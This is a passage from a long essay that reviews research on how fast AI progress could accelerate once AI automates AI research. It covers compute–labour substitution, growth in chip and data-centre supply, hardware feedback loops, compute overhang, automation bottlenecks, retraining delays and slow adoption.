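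The near-frontier version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the estimate couldn't detect whether companies ran fewer of them as they became more expensive, which would be a sign of substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The 90% estimate for OpenAI's experiments also suggests that much of the compute they counted as training was for research.

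Compute for AI research has grown far faster than the number of researchers. If raw compute and labour were strong complements, companies would by now have more chips than their researchers could use, and would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them. Instead, companies have kept spending more on chips, and researchers still want more of them. So either compute can replace labour fairly well, or useful experiments have become so much larger that the extra chips haven't created a surplus.

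### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Davidson argues that research depends on how many experiments a company can run, rather than how much compute it has, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. Better software would then increase both research labor and the number of experiments.

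More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments only if the test models can stay the same while the largest models improve. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and uses another 1,000 for its largest training run. If a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as the largest run, it takes 10 units, and the company can run 100 of them. If algorithms then become ten times as efficient, an experiment on the old kind of test model takes only one unit, so the company could run 1,000. But the company also uses the better algorithms in its largest run, which still takes 1,000 units and produces a much better model. If researchers have to test their ideas on models that have improved by the same proportion, each experiment still takes 10 units, and the company can still run only 100.

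Efficiency gains therefore cancel out if experiments and the largest runs grow together. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion looks impossible in that case, but they are unsure whether experiments have to grow this way.

Davidson replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. A sceptic can answer that the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which could have made up for the loss. A leading company may also have kept running as many large experiments by buying a bigger share of the world's chips. And some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come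 from larger training runs.

A company could also stop improving its largest model for a while. It would use each efficiency gain to run AI researchers and experiments on less compute, build up an enormous AI workforce, and then train a much more capable model. Meanwhile, its AI researchers would get no smarter, and competitors might overtake it. It would also have to find out, perhaps for the first time, whether all the improvements it had collected worked in a large model.

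Whitfill and Wu include a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If tests with a thousandth of the largest run's compute are good enough, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, since it raises the number of useful experiments only once. But AI researchers might get steadily better at extrapolating. Even one improvement could matter a great deal, because the speed limit in the constant-elasticity formula is proportional to K. Making experiments ten times smaller would raise a limit of 5.7 to 57. To keep progress accelerating, though, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller tests.

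### What small experiments can show

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers it a key question whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The best evidence for the sceptics comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. Together, the improvements they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold. Even with other improvements described in the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

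Much of the missing gain seems to come from ideas that help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or almost 12 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings came from the switch to the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more text.

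If this pattern continues, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would miss out on the growing benefits of older ideas and could overlook new ideas that look unimpressive in small tests. But a fixed stock can still be large, so a company with today's data centres could benefit immediately if AI researchers found something as good as the transformer. The experiments also show that small tests can identify such an idea. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than in today's leading systems. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design had won.

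Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. The estimate extrapolates trends from small experiments to about 100,000 times more compute, and the dependence on scale might change over that range. Better training data could explain much of the progress instead. In the year before the article appeared in February 2026, AI improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger training runs.

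Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because those were the ideas they looked for. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, but no one knows how many exist.

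The best evidence on the other side is *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). It found regular trends in models with only 4 million parameters, although many researchers had concluded that results from models with fewer than about 100 million were unreliable. Earlier researchers had missed the trends because small models are very sensitive to their training settings, such as how much the model changes after each batch of data. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no trend was visible. With 64 the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

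Small models take so little compute to train that researchers can try hundreds of settings. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues tested the method on the question of where in a transformer to put the steps that keep its internal numbers within a steady range, which had occupied the field for nearly three years. They reached the answer the field had settled on, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

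The researchers still needed judgement to reach that conclusion. When they extended the trends well past the model sizes they had tested, small random errors grew, and one version of the calculation predicted that the losing design would eventually do better. They relied instead on results close to those sizes and on how hard each design was to train. The experiments covered models of up to 134 million parameters, so they don't show that the method would work at the scale of a leading model.

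The method also works only for changes to the model, not to its training data. When models are trained on the same data, those that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, so researchers can judge a small model by its predictions alone. This no longer holds when the data changes. Epoch AI suggests that better data has driven much of the recent progress. If so, small experiments are least reliable in an area where AI researchers may have the most to gain.

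### Better researchers and other routes

Davidson expects capable AI to choose experiments much better than people do. It could stop unpromising tests early, combine several questions in one run and come up with better ideas. Estimates of σ from other industries compare more workers with fewer, so they don't show what happens when workers become smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

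Eight guesses are weak evidence, and they concern differences between people, not between people and superintelligence. A sceptic can also accept the sixfold gain and still object, because choosing experiments better speeds up research only until none are wasted. If nine in ten experiments now teach researchers nothing, perfect choices would make research at most ten times as fast. To go faster than that, AI would have to learn more from each useful experiment or do without experiments.

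An AI company may be able to do without some experiments. Davidson points out that the formula treats every kind of progress as dependent on the scarcest input, although a company can improve AI by several methods, such as building better tools around an existing model or generating better training data. If even one method needs little compute and allows enough progress, a shortage of compute for the others doesn't matter. Sceptics can reply that the methods that need little compute may stop yielding improvements before AI has improved enough. Generating data with AI also takes chips, as does training a model on that data to see whether it helps.

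Davidson also distrusts the estimates of ρ. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Over longer periods, economies seem to find ways to use whatever they have most of, and ρ is closer to zero. AI researchers might reorganise their work in this way within weeks. But compute could also limit research more than the formula implies so far outside the observed range, and finding ways to do research with fewer experiments may itself take many experiments.

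His own range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, rests largely on judgement. He considers it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up AI progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would do so less than thirtyfold. But the size of the maximum speed-up is the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe it is low. He also thinks that values within this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, however, the results differ considerably well before that: a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 32 times if it is 0.

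In 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. With a limit of 32 and β near 1, progress would return to its original pace long before effective compute had grown that much. Growth on that scale therefore requires ρ to be very close to 0, ideas to get harder to find only slowly, or experiments to need less and less compute.

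### What companies could measure

AI companies have much better evidence on this than anyone outside. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how these amounts change over time. With separate yearly figures for experiments and final training runs, researchers could repeat Whitfill and Wu's calculation without assuming that one is always a third of the other. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such spending.

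Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. This would cost little and would help to show how much each input matters now. But the answers could hardly be used to estimate ρ. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone speeds up research by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0, a difference too small for any manager to detect.

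Experiments with much larger differences in labour and compute would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, and it could use AI labour to keep the cost down. With 100 times as much labour and the same compute, a team would work about 4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. The trial would have to run long enough for the teams to use up the easy improvements, or it would make AI labour look more valuable than it is.

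AI companies could use their records of past experiments to check directly whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. A company could compare each adopted improvement's gain in small tests with its gain in the final model, and check how small the tests could have been without giving the wrong answer. If that size has stayed at a constant fraction of the largest run, the sceptics are probably right. If the fraction has been shrinking, and shrinks faster when AI designs the tests, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle. Records of adopted improvements leave out ideas that failed in small tests but would have worked in large ones, so a company would also have to try some of its rejected ideas at full size. As Ho and Whitfill point out, tests at that scale take as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run them.

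## How fast can the supply of compute grow?

If better software can't keep AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, takeoff can go only as fast as companies can get more chips, the power to run them and the money to pay for both. Forecasting takeoff would then mostly mean forecasting how quickly the supply of compute will grow.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers did this by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. The total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold would still rise by about half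 each year, as long as chips kept improving at the same rate.

Training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of compute only while leading developers use a rising share of that supply or train for longer. They can still increase their share because, as Epoch AI points out, others hold a lot of AI compute. But OpenAI and Anthropic may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their compute would then grow only about as fast as total production.

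Slower growth in compute could add years to takeoff. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If that is right, and better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, AI would cross the gap in about three and a half years with training compute growing fivefold a year. It would take about four and a half years at 2.5-fold growth and about six at 1.5-fold. The slower cases would take even longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed progress in algorithms.

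### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but one that needs a million has to wait for someone to build a data centre and perhaps a power station.

| Step | Size of investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
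| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Chip factories take so long to build partly because of their equipment. Most of it comes from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. Engineers then have to install the machines and adjust them until most of the chips work. Constructing the building for a new factory also took about two and a half years in the United States between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits.

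These delays would matter less if investors paid for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Epoch AI expected them instead to pay for one expansion, see whether it made money, and only then pay for the next, because no one knows how much money the extra compute would make. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Each expansion would take longer than the last, by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in size. On the existing trend, a developer like OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that the delays would push this to around 2035.

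### What companies built in 2026

The largest data centres have grown quickly so far. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. The largest data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI calculated that the record was doubling every seven months. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has since reached 1.5 million. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, which is near the short end of the 2025 estimate.

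Growth looks a little slower over the next two years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It describes the sites due after that as a return to the trend, but if the record rises from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, it will have doubled about every 11 months. Because so few sites set the record, a delay at one could change this rate considerably.

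Site records are also an indirect test, because the 2025 prediction was about all the compute a developer owns. Chip sales are a more direct test, though they cover the whole industry. The computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since, but 2023 was an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

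Epoch AI was right that large projects take years, but the slowdown it predicted hasn't clearly arrived, though it still could. A large site takes about two years to build, so most of those opening in 2027 are sites investors approved in 2025, and any new caution among investors wouldn't affect openings until about 2028.

### Money, power and politics

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by some of the largest builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any spending beyond that cash has to come from savings, borrowing or selling shares. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share. If it kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would reach about a tenth of GDP within four years.

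The Information argues that money is already the main limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, and the consulting firm McKinsey projects demand for 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's plans and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Both could be right, because a developer whose revenue is growing fast can raise money on terms that a smaller cloud company can't get.

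Developers also have to order capacity before they know how much they will need. Buying too much reduces their profits, while buying too little drives customers to rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little, and its paying customers faced usage limits and outages (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). If AI revenue disappointed investors, spending might stop growing. Growth in the computing power sold would then fall from about 2.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold.

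Power is another constraint. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build. The record for power capacity at a single computing site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Builders can save some time by applying for permits before they have the money, or by reopening old plants such as Three Mile Island.

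Local and national politics could also slow construction. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives. A national moratorium would matter a great deal because most of the world's capacity is in the United States. Companies could build elsewhere, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But a project that moved to a new country would have to restart much of its planning and construction.

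US export controls hold back Chinese developers much more than they reduce the world's total compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Some restricted chips still reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

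### When AI designs and builds the chips

AI could eventually loosen some of these limits. Chan and colleagues note that better chips already run the software engineers use to design the next ones, but people still do much of the work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe what might happen if AI took over that work.

In the chip technology loop, AI would do the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories would then make better chips, which would run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots would also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. More factories would make more chips, and the AI running on those chips would design better robots.

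Both loops are slower than the software loop, where the main delay is the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model. A factory takes months to adopt a new chip technology, and many more to produce a useful number of chips. If the world's stock of compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold over the next year will make up about 60% of the stock at the end of that year. Making all of those chips twice as good would therefore raise the total by only about 60%. In the production loop, the main delay is the years it takes to build a factory.

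AI will probably also automate these loops later than it automates software. Chipmakers' unwritten know-how is hard to train on, and their experiments take place in the physical world. Building factories also requires capable robots, and robotics has improved slowly.

But the hardware loops may be more likely to accelerate than the software loop once AI has automated them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They give about a 90% chance that all three together would accelerate. In the past, each doubling of effort in hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. In production, doubling the number of robots roughly doubles the number they can build, so even slightly better robot designs would make growth speed up. The probabilities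 are rough and leave out regulation and war.

The hardware loops could also increase compute a great deal. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chips could become about a million times better before reaching physical limits, though only about 100 times better with the current way of making them. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. In one of their scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows and later picks up again as AI improves chips and builds more of them.

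### How weak loops add up

Loops that would fade on their own can accelerate together. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and let r_s and r_c be the returns to research effort in each. If research labour doubles, software efficiency eventually doubles r_s times and chip performance r_c times. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it doubles r_s + r_c times. If the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to effective compute, progress accelerates when

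r_s + r_c > 1

With r_s at 0.7 and r_c at 0.5, neither loop is strong enough alone, but together they are.

AI doesn't have to do all the research for progress to accelerate. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks, and AI and human tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling effective compute then multiplies research labour by only 2^f, and progress accelerates if f(r_s + r_c) > 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of about 1.2 for r_s, and the historical record for hardware suggests about 5 for r_c, so AI would need to do about 16% of the tasks. The true threshold is probably higher, because the figure of 5 is based on all the resources that went into hardware research, including equipment, and AI would supply only the thinking.

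In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when growth in a whole economy becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential. Their model adds an economic loop to the technological one: higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. This depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each sector, and how much of each sector's work AI does.

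Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that if AI automates every sector equally, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13% of tasks. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Tasks in hardware research count for much more than tasks in making ordinary goods, because research effort has historically produced such large improvements in hardware. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

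These results rely heavily on the elasticity of 1. With a lower one, the tasks left to people would become bottlenecks and growth would eventually slow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. No one knows whether it would. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth. The 13% figure is therefore a weak guide to when a takeoff would start, though the model shows that takeoff could accelerate even if software alone can't sustain it.

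### Compute overhang

Takeoff speed also depends on how many chips exist when human-level AI arrives. A compute overhang is a large stock of chips that could run far more capable AI as soon as someone finds the right algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If human-level AI had arrived then and each copy needed ten of them, that stock could have run 2 million copies. After that, the number could have grown only as fast as factories made chips or researchers made the software more efficient. If researchers instead find the algorithms five years later, and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, the same AI could start with almost 200 million copies. This is why some people expect a slower takeoff if human-level AI arrives early.

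Anthropic's shortage of servers suggests that leading developers have few spare chips, but an overhang doesn't require them, because a company can replace a weaker model with a better one on chips already in use. The overhang would be smaller if the new AI had a very different design, because chips built for today's models might run it badly.

However, an early arrival may no longer help much. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could already run millions of expert-level AI researchers if they needed no more compute to run than today's models.

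More chips may bring human-level AI sooner, but they also allow more copies of it to run when it arrives, so the argument doesn't mean that building more chips makes takeoff slower. The overhang is smallest if good algorithms come early, while chips are still scarce. If developers are instead missing one important idea, as *Foom and Doom 1* argues, the stock of chips will keep growing until someone finds it, and the longer that takes, the faster takeoff is likely to be.

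## What else could keep takeoff slow?

Even at a company with plenty of chips, progress could be slowed by research tasks that AI can't do, the months it takes to train new models, or steps that can't start until earlier ones finish. Regulation, physical experiments and the time it takes people to change how they work would also delay AI's effects outside AI research.

### Tasks that resist automation

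Suppose AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and people still do the other 10%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10. Research can't go more than ten times as fast as before unless AI takes over some of the remaining work. If AI can do 99% of the work, the limit is 100 times.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives the general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

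speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job gets done only about 65% faster. Making that 40% instantaneous would raise the gain to just 67%. Most of the benefit comes from automating the last of the work, because going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speedup tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90% does.

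*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to the part of a job that is new enough to need human judgement. It also cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI could profitably automate 4.6% of tasks in the economy. By Amdahl's law, that would speed up work by less than 5%. But AI research is much easier to automate than the average job, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

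Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of human and AI work, but in practice a team can often use more of one and less of the other. If AI labour is nearly free, a company can test 50 versions of an idea instead of asking a senior researcher to pick the best one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity on those tasks.

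Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI builds all three into the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research can go at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times as fast as people could do it alone. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for less work on others. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times at 90% automation and about 130,000 times at 99%. A company would need an enormous AI workforce to get near those limits, and the value of 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy, so no one knows whether it fits AI research.

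In the model, people always have some tasks left, but their share keeps shrinking as AI improves. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without full automation. It requires two things:

- The human share must shrink fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double the speed limit set by the tasks people still do.
- AI must become cheaper to run fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies.

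Having more AI labour can't make up for automating too few tasks, or the reverse. If AI labour multiplies but the human share of tasks barely shrinks, the work is held up by the tasks people still do. If AI learns more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the company only spreads the same AI workforce over more work.

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking from METR's measurements of time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people do half the work now, they will do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. If σ is 0, the speed limit rises from 2 to 5, then to 12 and 31.

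Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, so three doublings would take a little over a year. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of this growth to better software. If the stock of chips stayed fixed and software kept improving at its recent pace, three doublings would take more than two years.

Tadepalli's best estimates meet both conditions. Each doubling of cumulative research produces about 3.45 doublings of the speed limit, but only 1.07 doublings of the supply of AI labour. The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli also ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The human share shrank fast enough in 85% of the runs, AI became cheaper fast enough in 56%, and both happened in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen.

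These results suggest that tasks that are hard to automate slow takeoff less than the cost of running AI does. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a short task may stay hard if it takes judgement that no one knows how to train. METR also used only tasks it could set and score, which leaves out much of the work of choosing what to research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, and that no one has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

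If AI could never do 2% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit research to 50 times its original speed. That would rule out endless acceleration, but a company at that limit would make a year of progress in about a week.

### Training runs that take months

A leading AI model takes three months or more to train, and a company can't use most improvements to its training methods until it has trained a new model with them. The standard model of takeoff leaves out this delay.

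Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that retraining slows acceleration but doesn't stop it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time.

Forethought estimates that software has to double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time. That takes one more doubling, which shortens the training run instead of making the model smarter. The pace then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

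Retraining makes more difference if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace of progress would have doubled with each doubling of software, retraining means it takes two software doublings instead. With Chan and colleagues' averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace rises from about 2.6 to 3.6, or roughly 40%.

This reasoning assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also built a simple model in which AI takes over research while runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months it takes for software quality to become infinite in the model, though real progress would reach some limit before then.

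| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take more than three times as long. Because the company has had no time to shorten its runs, retraining causes more delay after a sudden jump in ability, even though people usually associate such jumps with a fast takeoff.

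A company can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools and instructions, making it cheaper to run, or training it further on new tasks. Forethought thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff even if full training runs stayed long. Chan and colleagues list the same methods but consider it unclear how much they can improve a model.

### Work that has to happen in order

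Training adjusts a model's internal numbers many times in a row, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. Extra chips can process more data for each adjustment, but they can't start one before the previous one is finished. Much of research is also sequential, because the result of one experiment often determines which one to run next.

The standard model has no such limit. With λ at 0.7, a million times as many researchers make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a three-month project would take about eight minutes. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually over several rounds.

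Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model. This covers whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In the model, research goes only as fast as the scarcer input allows, whether that is researchers or parallelization technology. If a company has a million AI researchers but can use only 50,000 of them productively at once, adding another million achieves nothing until its tools improve.

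What happens after full automation depends on how fast those tools get better:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the standard model's result still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it.

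Past data can't easily distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks research has usually been limited by the number of researchers rather than by ways to use them, so estimates of r from past AI progress wouldn't reveal a ceiling that only a huge workforce would reach. Because such a ceiling may exist, an r above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion from software alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

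AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, don't need years of training, and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

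Automation also has benefits that don't depend on having more researchers. AI that thinks faster finishes a chain of reasoning sooner, and AI with better judgement needs fewer rounds of experiments. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and presents the argument mainly as a reason to doubt forecasts of when it will happen.

A company could test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because agents given longer might slow down just from running out of ideas. Repeating the trial with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

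In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects many kinds of friction to make AI progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. That would follow if friction grew along with the AI workforce, as it might when agents get in each other's way. If friction always wasted half of all research effort, progress would be slower but could still accelerate.

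### Why the effects could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that people and institutions determine how quickly a technology changes society, and that better AI won't remove most of the obstacles.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations restructure around what the technology makes possible. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan says that the last stage takes decades and has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

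Factories went through these stages with electricity. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which didn't help much. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. This also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and took about 40 years.

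Narayanan's account of software work fits Amdahl's law. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver software they can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging were only about a third of the job to begin with. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, the whole job would be done at most 1.5 times as fast.

Unreliable AI slows adoption too. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, because a company can give it only those. It is much less useful if it might fail at anything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Small differences in reliability matter in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing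 100 steps without an error. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 90%.

Regulation and physical experiments add delays that software companies can't control. Narayanan points out that testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, so even if an AI designed a cure for cancer tomorrow, the cure would still have to go through testing.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AI to have even less effect on growth figures. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that the economy would keep growing at roughly 2% a year. He noted that computers and mobile phones changed daily life without a visible jump in GDP, and that engineers have long used software to build better software. Patel objected that AI differs from earlier tools because it would supply labour itself. People still did most of the research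 after computers arrived, and the number of researchers grows slowly, so the effect of computers on growth is weak evidence of what would happen with a technology that could multiply the number of researchers within months.

### Does research need outside adoption?

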